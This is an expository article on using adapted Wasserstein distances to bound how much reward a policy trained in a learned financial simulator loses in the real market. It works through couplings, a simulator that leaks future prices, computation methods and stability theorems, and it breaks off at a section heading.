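# Can adapted Wasserstein error bounds certify that a policy trained in a learned simulator will work in the real environment?

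## What a transfer certificate has to say

Engineers and investors often train a decision rule in a simulator because practice in the real environment is slow, costly or impossible to repeat. When nobody understands the environment well enough to write the simulator by hand, they can fit a generative model to recorded data and train the rule on its samples. A transfer certificate is a guarantee, worked out before the rule is used, that its real performance will not fall below a stated level. Some mathematicians derive such guarantees from the adapted Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two random processes are, taking into account what a decision-maker knows at each moment.

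For example, Aghapour, Bayraktar and Yuan, in *Dynamic data generation and dynamic portfolio selection* (2025), fitted a diffusion model to the monthly returns of ten US industry portfolios from July 1926 to February 1999. A diffusion model is a generative model that turns random noise into realistic samples in small steps. Their data gave 860 training examples, each made up of one month and the twelve months before it. The examples overlap heavily and together cover only about 73 years. The fitted model generates a price path one month at a time, with each month conditional on the months before. For every year of the test period, the researchers drew 384 one-year paths from the model and trained a trading rule on them by reinforcement learning. They then ran the rule on the real returns from March 2010 to February 2025.

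Those fifteen years are evidence about the rule, but they are only one stretch of history. The evidence also arrived after the decisions were made, whereas a certificate would have had to exist in February 2010.

### Policies, values and kernels

P is the real process, the unknown probability law that produces the returns, and Q is the learned simulator, the law of the paths that the fitted model generates. A policy φ is a rule that chooses an action from the observations so far. Here an action splits the investor's money among the ten portfolios. The horizon T is the number of time steps, in this case twelve months.

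The value of a policy is its expected reward, or another stated objective, under a given law. Aghapour and colleagues use the expected gain minus a penalty proportional to the gain's variance. A policy φ has value V(Q, φ) under the simulator's law Q and V(P, φ) under the real environment's law P. The optimal value, V\*(Q) or V\*(P), is the best that any allowed policy attains under that law.

A kernel is the distribution of the next observation given the history. For example, after a year of falling prices, the kernel of P is the true distribution of next month's returns, and the kernel of Q is the distribution the model draws them from. The simulator feeds its own output back in as history, so an error in one month's kernel changes the histories it uses to generate all later months.

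A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and that multiple is its Lipschitz constant. For example, the gain on two shares is a Lipschitz function of the share price with constant 2.

### Matching one law with another

Suppose a fund's real monthly return is −1% or +3%, each with probability 0.5, while the simulator gives −1% with probability 0.4 and +3% with probability 0.6. We can compare the two distributions by pairing their outcomes. A coupling is a joint distribution of the real and simulated returns that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. It specifies the probability of each pair of outcomes.

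One coupling draws the two returns independently. They then differ half the time, by 4 percentage points each time, so the average difference is 2 points. A better coupling pairs equal returns as far as the probabilities allow. It pairs simulated +3% with all of the real +3% and with 0.1 of probability from the real −1%, so the average difference is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points. The ordinary Wasserstein distance between two laws is the smallest average difference that any coupling gives, which here is 0.4 points.

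The distance limits errors in expected reward. *Approximation of Multistage Stochastic Processes* (Pflug and Pichler, 2026) starts from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, by which the expected values of a Lipschitz reward under two laws differ by at most the reward's Lipschitz constant times the distance between the laws. The fund's expected return is 1.0% in reality and 1.4% in the simulator, a gap of 0.4 points, which equals the limit. An investor who borrows to double the position has a reward with constant 2 and a gap of 0.8 points.

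This is enough for a single decision fixed in advance. A policy that reacts to each month's news needs a stronger guarantee. Pflug and Pichler point out that a simulator can be close in Wasserstein distance and still lead to large errors in decisions if it gets the conditional laws wrong. The adapted Wasserstein distance, AW, minimizes the same quantity as the ordinary distance, W, but only over couplings that never use one process's future to match the other's present, so AW is never smaller than W.

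### Two meanings of transfer

A policy can "transfer" in two senses. Performance transfer means that the policy scores about as well under P as it did under Q. Near-optimality transfer means that it scores nearly as well under P as the best policy for P. One can hold without the other, even in a problem with no dynamics.

Take an investor who must put everything into fund A or fund B, and let the value be the expected annual return in per cent. Training picks the fund with the higher simulated return, which is A in each of these cases:

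| Case | A, simulated | B, simulated | A, real | B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator too optimistic about both | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulator too pessimistic about B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Simulator has the funds the wrong way round | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

With an over-optimistic simulator, the investor chooses the better fund, so near-optimality transfers perfectly, but earns 4 instead of the predicted 9. With a simulator that underrates fund B, the investor earns the predicted 4 but misses the 9 that B would have paid. So the transfer of near-optimality doesn't imply the transfer of predicted earnings, or the reverse.

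In the swapped-funds example, the optimal values under the two laws are both 9, yet the trained policy earns 2. A small gap between optimal values is therefore not, by itself, evidence about the deployed policy. Many theorems in this field concern only that gap. *A Distance for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Models* (Pflug and Pichler, 2012) defines the error of an approximation as the real cost of the carried-over solution minus the best real cost, which is the near-optimality question, but its main theorem bounds the difference between the two optimal values.

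*Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) gives two separate inequalities for a trader who uses a model to hedge, that is, to trade so as to cover a future payment. The "weak" inequality shows that if a strategy hedges well in the model, some strategy, perhaps a different one, hedges nearly as well in reality. The "strong" inequality applies when the trader keeps the original strategy, and it has an extra error term that grows with how sharply the strategy reacts to prices. Someone deploying a trained policy uses in reality the same policy that was trained in the simulator, so they need a result of the strong kind.

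### The general form, and what to ask of it

For their portfolio problem, Aghapour and colleagues prove a bound about the trained policy itself:

real value of the policy ≥ best real value − training error − constant × distance,

or, in symbols,

V(P, φ) ≥ V\*(P) − ε − C · AW(P, Q).

The bound combines three comparisons. The policy's real value is close to its simulated value, its simulated value is within ε of the best in the simulator, and the best value in the simulator is close to the best in reality. The first and third gaps are each at most a constant times the distance, and C is the sum of the two constants.

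Suppose the best real value is 8, the training error is 0.5, the distance is 0.2 and the constant is 6. The policy's real value is then at least 8 − 0.5 − 6 × 0.2 = 6.3. With a constant of 60, the lower bound is −4.5, which is still true but vacuous because it doesn't rule out any outcome that anyone was worried about.

There is a catch in the first term. Nobody knows the best real value, so the inequality limits how much the policy leaves on the table and puts no floor under what it earns. A floor comes from the first comparison alone:

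V(P, φ) ≥ V(Q, φ) − C₁ · W(P, Q).

Here anyone can estimate V(Q, φ) as precisely as they like by running the trained policy on fresh simulated paths. If the policy scores 7.5 in the simulator and C₁ is 3, its value in the real environment is at least 7.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 6.9, since W is at most 0.2. This performance-transfer statement does not involve the training error, and it does not rule out a much better policy that training failed to find.

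An inequality of either form becomes a certificate only when every term is known or can be bounded from data. Its assumptions must be stated so that a sceptic can dispute them. It must also come with a stated probability of being wrong, because an unlucky sample can make a poor simulator look accurate. Finally, the resulting bound must be tight enough to affect the decision to deploy. Checking the portfolio bound against this standard requires four quantities.

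The training error is the difference in score between the trained policy and the best policy in the simulator. Running the trained policy measures its score but not the best policy's, and reinforcement learning does not generally provide the size of the gap. Aghapour and colleagues leave a quantitative analysis of this error to future work.

The stability constant, C, multiplies the distance. Their theorem does not give a number for C, which depends on the investor's risk aversion, the horizon, the position limit, the policy's Lipschitz constant, and bounds on the size of price movements under both laws. Published values for such constants can be very loose. For the tail risk left after hedging a call option with at most one unit of the asset, the general theorem of Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues multiplies the distance by more than 12. In the simplest Brownian model, where they can compute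 the answer exactly, the true multiple over one unit of time is about 0.4, so the general theorem overstates the possible error there by a factor of 30 or more.

We cannot compute the distance AW(P, Q) directly because P is unknown. Aghapour and colleagues bound it in terms of how accurately the diffusion model has learned its target, but they take that accuracy as given and do not give a probability that the model achieves it.

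The fourth quantity is the policy's regularity, measured by its Lipschitz constant. Under the rule "hold shares if last month's return was positive, otherwise hold cash", returns of +0.01% and −0.01% lead to opposite positions. The rule therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the theorem does not apply, however good the simulator is. A neural network may behave almost as abruptly. Aghapour and colleagues call the regularity condition crucial and leave open whether it can be relaxed.

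So they have proved a theorem about what would follow if certain quantities were small, and turning it into a certificate would take further work on all four. For the stated chance of error, at least, Pflug and Pichler's 2026 paper offers a method to copy. It shows how to build a random tree of scenarios whose adapted distance from the original process exceeds a chosen δ with probability at most η. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra scenarios, since their number grows only with a power of log(1/η), but improving the accuracy takes many more. With three stages, halving δ multiplies the number by about 64. The method also draws many independent continuations from the true kernel at every branch of the tree, and a large part of the difficulty is that real data usually contain only one continuation for each history.

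### Exogenous and controlled environments

The discussion so far assumes that the investor is too small to move prices. The price process is then exogenous, meaning that its law does not depend on the policy's actions, although the investor's wealth does. One simulator therefore works for every policy. So does one recorded price path, because we can calculate from it what a different policy would have earned.

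By contrast, a fund selling a very large holding pushes down the price of its own later sales. This is a controlled environment, meaning that the next state depends on the policy's actions. Its kernels take both the history and the action as inputs, and each policy produces its own law of paths, so there is no longer a single P to compare with a single Q. The data also cover less than they appear to, because they show only what followed the actions that somebody took. Aghapour and colleagues state that their analysis excludes market impact and other effects of decisions on the environment.

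### Where the method comes from

The idea comes from multistage stochastic optimisation, the study of planning problems in which decisions alternate with new information, such as running a power system or a pension fund. Planners replace a complicated random process with a finite tree of scenarios, and need to know how much error the replacement introduces. In *Version-independence and nested distributions in multistage stochastic optimization* (2009), Pflug combined a process's values and its flow of information into a single object, the nested distribution, and defined a distance between nested distributions. A 2012 theorem by Pflug and Pichler related that distance to optimal values. *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (Gao, Arora and Huang, 2022) states that this "nested distance" is what researchers in optimal transport and mathematical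 finance call the bicausal or adapted Wasserstein distance.

Researchers in finance began using the adapted Wasserstein distance to compare a process with a model of it that might be wrong, rather than with a convenient tree. *Incorporating statistical model error into the calculation of acceptability prices* (Glanzer, Pflug and Pichler, 2017) tused the distance to allow for statistical error in pricing. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues followed with results on hedging and on maximising expected utility.

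Researchers have since applied the idea to generative models. *Time-Causal VAE* (2024) trains a network to compress and reconstruct price paths without looking ahead. For a cost-minimisation problem, the lowest cost on its generated paths, together with the training losses, gives a conservative upper limit on the lowest cost under the law of the data. This result also concerns optimal values, so the warning from the swapped funds applies. The portfolio theorem of Aghapour and colleagues, published a year later, also covers the trained policy.

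Moving from scenario trees to learned simulators made the problem harder. A planner who builds a scenario tree starts from an already specified process and can in principle measure how far the tree departs from it. Someone who fits a simulator to 860 overlapping examples knows the real process only through those examples.

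## Choosing a distance that respects what is known when

An investor's decision each month can use only what the investor has seen by then. A simulator can be very close to reality in ordinary Wasserstein distance and still reveal next month's price in advance. A policy trained in it then learns to trade on information that the real market never provides. The adapted Wasserstein distance between such a simulator and reality is large.

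### A simulator that leaks the future

Aghapour and colleagues give an example, adapted from one by Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues, that is small enough to check by hand. There is one share, two months and no interest. In the real market P, the price starts at 1, is still 1 after the first month, and ends at 2, 1 or 0 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In the simulator Q the price nearly always moves by a small amount, 1/n, in the first month. With n = 10 the simulated paths are these:

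| Price after month 1 | Probability | Price after month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 49.5% | 2 or 1, equally likely |
| 1.0 | 1% | 2 (75%) or 0 (25%) |
| 0.9 | 49.5% | 1 or 0, equally likely |

The small first move reveals the direction of the large second one. After 1.1 the price never falls to 0, and after 0.9 it never rises to 2. Neither market offers a riskless profit, so a routine check for arbitrage would not detect the fault.

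The example uses W₂, the Wasserstein distance based on squared differences. We add up the squared price differences over both months, average over the matched paths, and take the square root. The coupling that minimizes this average pairs simulated and real paths that end at the same price, as far as the probabilities allow. The first-month prices then differ by 0.1 in 99% of cases, which adds 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 to the average. The simulated price also ends at 2 slightly too often (25.5% of the time instead of 25%), so 0.005 of probability has to move from 2 to 1, which adds another 0.005. The total is 0.0149, and W₂ is 0.122.

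An investor trained in the simulator starts with wealth 1 and maximizes expected final wealth minus half its variance, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. By the formulas of Aghapour and colleagues, her best policy is to hold nothing in the first month. She then buys 1.60 shares if the price is 1.1, sells 1.60 shares short if it is 0.9, and buys 0.82 shares if it is still 1. This policy has a value of 1.318 in the simulator.

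In the real market the price is always 1 after the first month, so she always buys 0.818 shares. Their expected gain is zero, but their variance reduces her real value to 1 − 0.818²/4 = 0.833. An investor who never trades gets 1.

The false signals at 1.1 and 0.9 account for more than 99% of the simulated gain, but they never occur in reality, so she loses nothing from them there. Her real loss comes from the middle row of the table, where the simulated odds after an unchanged price are wrong. Every real path goes through an unchanged price, but only 1% of simulated paths do, so the error barely affects W₂.

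### Causal and bicausal couplings

Write X for the real path and Y for the simulated one. A coupling π is causal from X to Y if, for every time t,

π(Y₁, …, Yₜ | X₁, …, X_T) = π(Y₁, …, Yₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ).

In words, once we know the real path up to time t, the rest of it tells us nothing more about the simulated path up to time t. The coupling is bicausal if the same condition also holds with X and Y exchanged. The adapted Wasserstein distance of order p is then

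AWₚ(P, Q) = the least value of ( E[ |X₁ − Y₁|ᵖ + … + |X_T − Y_T|ᵖ ] )^(1/p) over all bicausal couplings.

With p = 1 this is an average difference, and with p = 2 it is a root-mean-square difference, which gives more weight to large differences.

*Scalable Bi-causal Optimal Transport via KL Relaxation and Policy Gradients* (Cao, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. A coupling is bicausal if and only if, at each step, it draws the next real value and the next simulated value together so that each follows its own kernel given its own past. The two draws can depend on each other in any way.

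The coupling that gave 0.122 breaks the rule. It matches a real path ending at 2 with a simulated path that is at 1.1 in month 1, so the simulated price in month 1 depends on the real price in month 2.

Both directions of the condition matter. *All Adapted Topologies are Equal* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) also defines a one-sided distance, which requires causality in only one direction and is not symmetric. In the leaky example, causality from the simulator to reality only forbids the real first-month price from depending on the simulated future. That price is always 1, so this excludes nothing and the distance stays at 0.122. Checking only this direction would therefore miss the leak. Causality from reality to the simulator excludes the cheating match, and the distance rises to 0.714.

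### Working backwards through a tree

When both processes have finitely many outcomes, we can draw each as a scenario tree. Each node stands for a history, with a price and a probability of being reached from the node before it. Pflug and Pichler showed that the distance between two trees can be computed by backward recursion.

Let D(k, l) be the least expected squared difference still to come when the real process is at node k and the simulated one at node l. At the end of the trees D is zero. At any earlier pair of nodes,

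D(k, l) = the least value of Σ π(r, s) · [ (price at r − price at s)² + D(r, s) ],

where r runs over the nodes that can follow k, and s over those that can follow l. The numbers π(r, s) are the joint probabilities of the next step. Summed over s they must give the real probability of r, and summed over r the simulated probability of s. Each pair of nodes therefore poses an ordinary transport problem whose costs already include the distances between the subtrees. The value of D at the two roots is AW₂ squared.

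In the leaky example the real tree has one node after the first month and the simulated tree has three, so there are three problems to solve before the root. At 1.1 we must match final prices of 2 or 1, equally likely, with the real 2, 1 or 0. Half of the probability has to move by 1, so D = 0.5. The other two nodes also give 0.5. At the root there is no choice to make, because all three simulated nodes must match the single real one:

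AW₂² = 0.495 × (0.01 + 0.5) + 0.01 × (0 + 0.5) + 0.495 × (0.01 + 0.5) = 0.5099.

AW₂ is therefore 0.714, almost six times W₂. Aghapour and colleagues leave out the small first-month cost and state a lower limit of √0.5, or 0.707. Their formulas also show what happens as the false signals become fainter:

| n | W₂ | AW₂ | Value in simulator | Value in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.714 | 1.318 | 0.833 |
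| 100 | 0.012 | 0.707 | 1.480 | 0.760 |
| limit | 0 | 0.707 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The ordinary Wasserstein distance to the real environment is ten times smaller for the simulator with n = 100 than for the one with n = 10, but the policy trained in the n = 100 simulator does worse.

### Deciding what counts as known

So far "what is known" has meant past prices, but it often includes more. In that case, the probability distribution of the prices doesn't determine what the decision-maker knows at each time. *New Algorithms And Fast Implementations To Approximate Stochastic Processes* (Kirui, Pflug and Pichler, 2020) shows three scenario trees with the same paths and path probabilities, which differ only in when they branch. If a tree branches early, the decision-maker learns early which path she is on, even if the price hasn't moved yet.

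*The geometry of the adapted Bures-Wasserstein space* (Acciaio, Bartl and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of processes for which we can calculate the difference between W₂ and AW₂. In both, the price change is zero in the first month and normally distributed with variance 2 in the second. In one, half of that variance comes from a shock that the observer already sees in the first month. W₂ is zero because the laws of the prices are identical, but the paper's formula gives an AW₂ of 1.08.

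As n grows, the leaky simulators approach a market of this sort. The first-month price move shrinks to zero but remains informative. In the limit, prices behave exactly as in reality, and the investor receives a private tip after the first month. A probability law for prices alone cannot describe that limit. *Adapted Optimal Transport Between Filtered Gaussian Processes* (Gunasingam and Wong, 2026) and other papers therefore use "filtered processes", which pair a process with a record of what an observer knows at each time.

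A certificate therefore requires listing the policy's inputs before choosing the distance. If a trading rule reads news reports as well as prices, a small AW distance between the real and simulated prices is not enough to certify the rule. Both the real and simulated processes must also include the reports.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation

Two other measures are common in work on generative models. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two laws give to the same outcome. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

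To compare all four, we add a second simulator that is slightly inaccurate but leaks no information. Its price stays at 1 in the first month and then ends at 1.9, 1.05, 0.95 or 0.1, each with probability 1/4. The average final price is 1, as in reality, so the best policy in both this simulator and the real market is not to trade.

| | Slightly inaccurate simulator | Leaky simulator, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
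| W₂ | 0.079 | 0.122 |
| AW₂ | 0.079 | 0.714 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.99 |
| KL | infinite | infinite |
| Best policy's value in simulator | 1 | 1.318 |
| Same policy's value in reality | 1 | 0.833 |

Only AW clearly distinguishes the two simulators. Total variation is even slightly larger for the harmless one, because it counts final prices of 1.9 and 2 as completely different. KL is infinite whenever one law gives positive probability to an event that the other rules out.

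Such mismatches are common in practice. Aghapour and colleagues describe a market in which a few shared shocks drive many assets. With ten assets, three shocks a month and twelve months, a path consists of 120 numbers but can vary in at most 10 + 3 × 11 = 43 independent directions. If a simulator adds any noise in the other 77 directions, however small, the KL divergence between the simulator and the real market is infinite.

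Both measures do have strengths. KL over a whole path is the sum of the expected errors in each month's kernel, so it registers leaks that W can miss. If the reward lies between 0 and R and the process is exogenous, the value of any policy differs between the two laws by at most R times their total variation. This holds however abruptly the policy reacts to prices, whereas bounds based on AW usually need some smoothness, as the next section explains. The guarantee is excellent when the total variation is small, but almost vacuous when it is 0.99.

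Unlike the other two, AW also requires us to choose how to measure the gap between two outcomes. If we quote prices in cents instead of dollars, AW becomes a hundred times larger, and the constant that multiplies it must shrink to match. The definition of AW also varies. For their hedging results, Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues split each process into a predictable trend and unpredictable fluctuations and compare those separately. In discrete time their version is equivalent to the one above, but it gives different numbers, so a bound that combines a constant proved for one version with a distance computed for the other may be wrong.

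### One kind of convergence, many possible rates

Economists and probabilists devised several such notions of closeness before anyone knew how they were related. Hellwig's notion compares the joint law of the past and the forecast of the future. Aldous's notion compares the whole sequence of forecasts an observer makes as a path unfolds. A third treats two laws as close if they give similar values in optimal stopping problems, such as deciding when to exercise an option.

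Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues proved in *All Adapted Topologies are Equal* that, over a finite number of time steps, the same sequences of laws converge under all of these notions, under AW, and under the larger of the two one-sided causal distances. If prices have no upper limit, the result also requires certain averages of their size to converge. *A note on the adapted weak topology in discrete time* (2022) treats the same family of notions for filtered processes.

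The result is a good reason to use AW, because convergence in AW is the weakest kind that makes the values of optimal stopping problems converge. But the result applies only to a sequence of simulators approaching reality, whereas a certificate is about one simulator at a finite distance from it.

If a price is always 1 in reality, and a simulator gives 2 with probability 0.0001 and 1 otherwise, then AW₁ is 0.0001 and AW₂ is √0.0001 = 0.01, a hundred times larger. Both distances go to zero as the error becomes rarer, and they are equivalent under the theorem. The theorem doesn't give the rate at which the lost reward shrinks with either distance, or how much data is needed to make either one small.

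### Computing AW between two known laws

Suppose for now that we know both laws completely. A later section covers estimating the distance from samples. *Fused ultrametric Gromov-Wasserstein for Scenario Tree generation in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2026) describes a trade-off found throughout decades of research on scenario trees. Methods based on W are fast because they ignore the order in which information arrives, while methods based on AW take that order into account but are slower.

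Computing the distance between two trees recursively means solving one transport problem for every pair of nodes at the same time step. For two twelve-month trees that split in two every month, that is about 5.6 million tiny problems. With five branches a month, it is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. *Nested distance for stagewise-independent processes* (Cabral and da Costa, 2018) calls the calculation prohibitive for general distributions.

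Structure in the processes can greatly reduce the work. If both are Markov, meaning that the next step depends only on the current state, we can merge histories that lead to the same state. If up and down moves also cancel, the binary trees need only 650 problems. If each month is independent of all earlier ones in both processes, Cabral and da Costa prove that AWₚᵖ is the sum of the Wₚᵖ distances between the monthly distributions, so twelve problems are enough.

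That last shortcut is easy to misuse. It doesn't apply to the leaky simulator, where the second month depends on the first. Adding the monthly distances anyway gives 0.0099 + 0.005 = 0.0149, the same misleading value as the ordinary distance.

Other work speeds up the general recursion or avoids it. *Nested Optimal Transport Distances* (2025) rounds paths to a grid and solves all the node pairs at each time step in parallel. *Forward-Backward Quantization of Scenario Processes in Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization* (2025) bounds AW below by W and above by the sum over time steps of the largest distance between conditional laws. Both bounds are easier to compute than AW, but the gap between them can be wide because one badly modelled history, however rare, is enough to raise the upper bound.

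**Gaussian processes.** If all the variables are jointly normal, there is an exact formula. For one asset with mean zero, write each month's value as a weighted sum of independent standard shocks, one new shock a month, and put the weights in a table L for the real process and M for the simulator. Take real returns that are independent with variance 1, and simulated returns that also have variance 1 but a correlation of 0.6 from one month to the next:

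- real: X₁ = ε₁ and X₂ = ε₂
- simulated: Y₁ = ε₁ and Y₂ = 0.6 ε₁ + 0.8 ε₂

AW₂² is the sum of the squared differences between the weights, 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.4, so AW₂ is 0.63. (In general we may first flip the sign of any shock if that brings the tables closer.) The ordinary distance W₂ is 0.45.

For several assets, Acciaio and colleagues write AW₂² as the smallest squared difference between L and M after rotating M's shocks within each month. The formula for W₂ differs only in that it also allows rotations that mix shocks from different months, which amounts to using the future.

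Replacing two processes with Gaussian ones that have the same means and covariances never increases W₂, so the Gaussian formula for W₂ gives a lower bound even when the processes aren't Gaussian. Gunasingam and Wong show that this fails for AW₂ in general. If someone fits covariances to non-normal returns and puts them into the Gaussian formula for AW₂, the result may be higher or lower than the true distance.

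**General continuous processes.** The method of Cao and colleagues needs no grid. A bicausal coupling must reproduce both kernels exactly at every step, which is hard to enforce in a neural network. They therefore let the network generate pairs of paths freely and add a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the required kernels. They train the network by policy gradients, a reinforcement-learning technique that adjusts a random generator to reduce a loss. They prove that the minimum of the penalised problem converges to the true minimum as β grows.

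One test uses two five-step random walks that start at 1 and 2 and whose steps have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, respectively. The exact squared distance over the five steps is 8.75. The method gave 8.40 with β = 10, an error of 4%, and 8.75 with β = 50, an error of about 0.1%. With five prices per process instead of one, the error rose to 3.7%. A run of 50 training steps took 31.6 seconds including compilation, compared with 35.6 seconds reported for an earlier method, and later runs took about one second each. The largest synthetic experiment had three assets and ten steps, which is smaller than the portfolio problem with ten industries and twelve months.

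The direction of the error matters more for a certificate than its size. Every bicausal coupling is also allowed in the penalised problem, with zero penalty, so the penalised minimum can't exceed the true squared distance. Imperfect training can raise the estimate above that minimum, and with five prices per process the estimate was 45.4 instead of 43.75. A single run therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. A certificate needs an upper bound, and the safe way to get one is to construct a coupling that satisfies the bicausal condition exactly. Its transport cost can't be less than the true squared distance, even if the coupling is far from optimal.

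## Turning a distance into a bound on lost reward

To interpret a distance of 0.05 between the simulator and reality, an investor has to convert it into lost reward by multiplying it by the stability constant. She needs the adapted distance if she is comparing the best value in the simulator with the best value in reality. The ordinary distance is enough for comparing one policy's values in the two, but the policy's actions must not change too sharply with what it observes.

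### Copying a policy from one law to the other

Suppose an investor sees X₁, chooses an action a, then sees X₂ and receives the reward r(X₁, X₂, a). Assume the reward is Lipschitz in the observations, with the same constant L for every action. Assume also that the problem is convex, meaning that the average of two allowed actions is also allowed and earns at least the average of their rewards.

Let φ be the best policy under P. To show that the best value in the simulator cannot be much lower, it is enough to find one policy ψ that does nearly as well under Q as φ does under P. Take any bicausal coupling of the real path X with the simulated path Y, and define

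ψ(y₁) = E[ φ(X₁) | Y₁ = y₁ ].

After seeing y₁, the investor looks at the real histories that the coupling matches with y₁ and averages the actions that φ chooses after them. If φ holds two shares after half of these histories and none after the other half, ψ holds one share. Its value in the simulator is

V(Q, ψ) = E[ r(Y₁, Y₂, ψ(Y₁)) ]

≥ E[ r(Y₁, Y₂, φ(X₁)) ]

≥ E[ r(X₁, X₂, φ(X₁)) ] − L · E[ |X₁ − Y₁| + |X₂ − Y₂| ].

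The first inequality holds because an averaged action earns at least the average reward. The next one replaces the simulated observations with the real ones, which costs at most L times the difference between them. What remains in front of the minus sign is V\*(P). Choosing the coupling with the smallest average difference gives V\*(Q) ≥ V\*(P) − L · AW₁(P, Q). The same argument with the two laws exchanged completes the result:

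|V\*(P) − V\*(Q)| ≤ L · AW₁(P, Q).

Bicausality matters in the first inequality. The reward there depends on Y₂, so we have to average over the X₁ that match the whole simulated path, but ψ may use only Y₁, so it averages over the X₁ that match Y₁. The two averages agree if Y₂ carries no further information about X₁ once we know Y₁, which is the causal condition from the simulator to reality. Under an ordinary coupling they can differ, and the averaged policy would then have to use tomorrow's price to trade today.

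Copying φ into the simulator limits how far the simulator can understate the best real value, and copying the simulator's best policy into reality limits how far the simulator can overstate it. The second argument uses causality from reality to the simulator, the direction in which the previous section's leaky market is far from the real one.

The same inequality needs the set of allowed actions to be convex. An investor who may hold only zero shares or one share, for example, cannot hold the average, half a share. Instead, after seeing y₁, she can draw one of the matching real histories at random and take the action φ takes after that history. Her expected reward is then exactly E[ r(Y₁, Y₂, φ(X₁)) ], and the proof continues without assuming concavity. She can also avoid randomising when she acts. Her expected reward is an average over all possible outcomes of the draws, so fixing those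 outcomes in advance in at least one way gives a deterministic policy that does at least as well.

### The general theorem

The 2012 theorem of Pflug and Pichler extends the averaging argument to any number of steps. They write it for a loss to be minimised, and assume three things:

- The decision at each time uses only the information available then, and the allowed decisions form a convex set.
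- For every scenario, the loss is convex in the whole sequence of decisions.
- For every fixed sequence of decisions, the losses in two scenarios differ by at most L · dᵝ, where d is the sum over time of the distances between the scenarios. The exponent β is at most 1, and L and β are the same for all decisions.

The optimal values under the two laws then differ by at most L · AWᵝ. When β = 1, the last condition is the Lipschitz condition, and the bound is the one from the two-step proof.

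For β = 1, they also show that no smaller constant works for every problem. Their proof constructs a problem in which the decision is a way of matching the paths of one process with those of the other, and the loss is the average distance between matched paths. The optimal loss is zero under one law and exactly AW₁ under the other. The gap may be much smaller for a particular trading problem, but proving this requires using properties of that problem.

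For a trader who holds between −K and K shares at every date and wants the highest expected gain, the constant for AW₁ is 2K, however many trades there are. The gain is the sum of each holding times the next price change. Each price appears in at most two of these terms, so moving one price by a dollar changes the gain by at most 2K dollars. Without a position limit, no finite constant exists.

The theorem assumes one fixed set of allowed trades, so it does not cover a rule such as "never spend more than you own", which makes the allowed trades depend on the price path. Yang, Chen and Xu (2026), in *Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision*, allow constraints that depend on the history, the previous decision and a state that decisions can influence. They bound how far both the optimal value and the set of optimal decisions can move. Their bounds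 for errors in the external process avoid the nested distance, but they assume that its kernels are Lipschitz, so that similar histories have similar forecasts. In the leaky market with n = 10, histories 0.2 apart have forecasts one unit apart, and the ratio of forecast distance to history distance grows in proportion to n. Their approach therefore either excludes the kind of error that the adapted distance detects or accounts for it through a large constant.

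### A bound small enough to use

Let X₁ be standard normal and X₂ = 0.5 · X₁ + noise, where the noise is also standard normal. The simulator is correct except that it uses 0.45 instead of 0.5. After seeing X₁, the investor chooses a position a between −1 and 1 and earns a · (X₂ − X₁).

If both processes share the same first value and the same noise, the coupling is bicausal. The matched paths differ only in the second value, by 0.05 · X₁, so AW₂ is at most 0.05. The Gaussian formula in the previous section gives exactly 0.05. For a fixed position, the rewards on two paths differ by at most √2 times the straight-line distance between the paths. The optimal values therefore differ by at most √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.071.

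Here we can also compute the true gap. After a first value x, the expected change is −0.5x in reality and −0.55x in the simulator. The best policy in both is −sign(X₁), which is fully short after a positive value and fully long after a negative one. It earns 0.5 · E|X₁| = 0.399 in reality and 0.439 in the simulator, a gap of 0.040.

So the bound is less than twice the quantity it bounds. An investor who knows the simulated optimum and the distance can conclude that some policy earns at least 0.439 − 0.071 = 0.368 in the real environment. With AW₁ the bound is exact, because the average difference under the same coupling is 0.05 · E|X₁| = 0.040 and the constant is 1.

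### Hedging and utility

Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues consider a trader who owes a payment that is Lipschitz in the price path with constant L. She starts with a fixed sum and holds at most k units of the asset at any time. Her shortfall is whatever part of the payment her starting sum and trading gains fail to cover. For every strategy H designed in the simulator, there is a strategy G within the same limit such that

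average real shortfall of G ≤ average simulated shortfall of H + 6(k + L) · AW₁.

This is the "weak" inequality from the first section. The shortfall is convex in the strategy, so an averaged strategy works here too. If the trader keeps H itself, and H's holdings are Lipschitz in the price path with constant ℓ, the right-hand side gains the term 12√2 · ℓ · S · AW₂. S measures the size of the price movements under whichever of the two laws has smaller movements, so it is at most the size under the simulator, which the trader can calculate.

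Both inequalities concern averages. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues point out that a hedge that always covers the payment in one model may not always cover it in a nearby one, even with a single trading period. The inequalities guarantee only that the hedge's average shortfall in the nearby model is small.

The constants get worse for tail risk. Average value at risk at level α is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, and its constant is 6(k + L)/α. For a call option hedged with at most one unit, at the common level of 5%, that is 6 × 2 / 0.05 = 240. In the simplest Brownian model, the true constant is about 0.4 however small α is, so the general bound at the 5% level is about 600 times too large.

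For an investor who maximises expected utility, they prove that the highest expected utilities attainable under the two laws differ by at most a constant times AWₚ. The utility function must be concave and increasing, and its slope at wealth x may grow no faster than |x|ᵖ⁻¹. This excludes exponential utility, a standard choice in finance, because its slope grows exponentially as losses increase. The theorem establishes that the constant exists but does not give its value, and it applies only to optimal values.

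### Mean-variance investing

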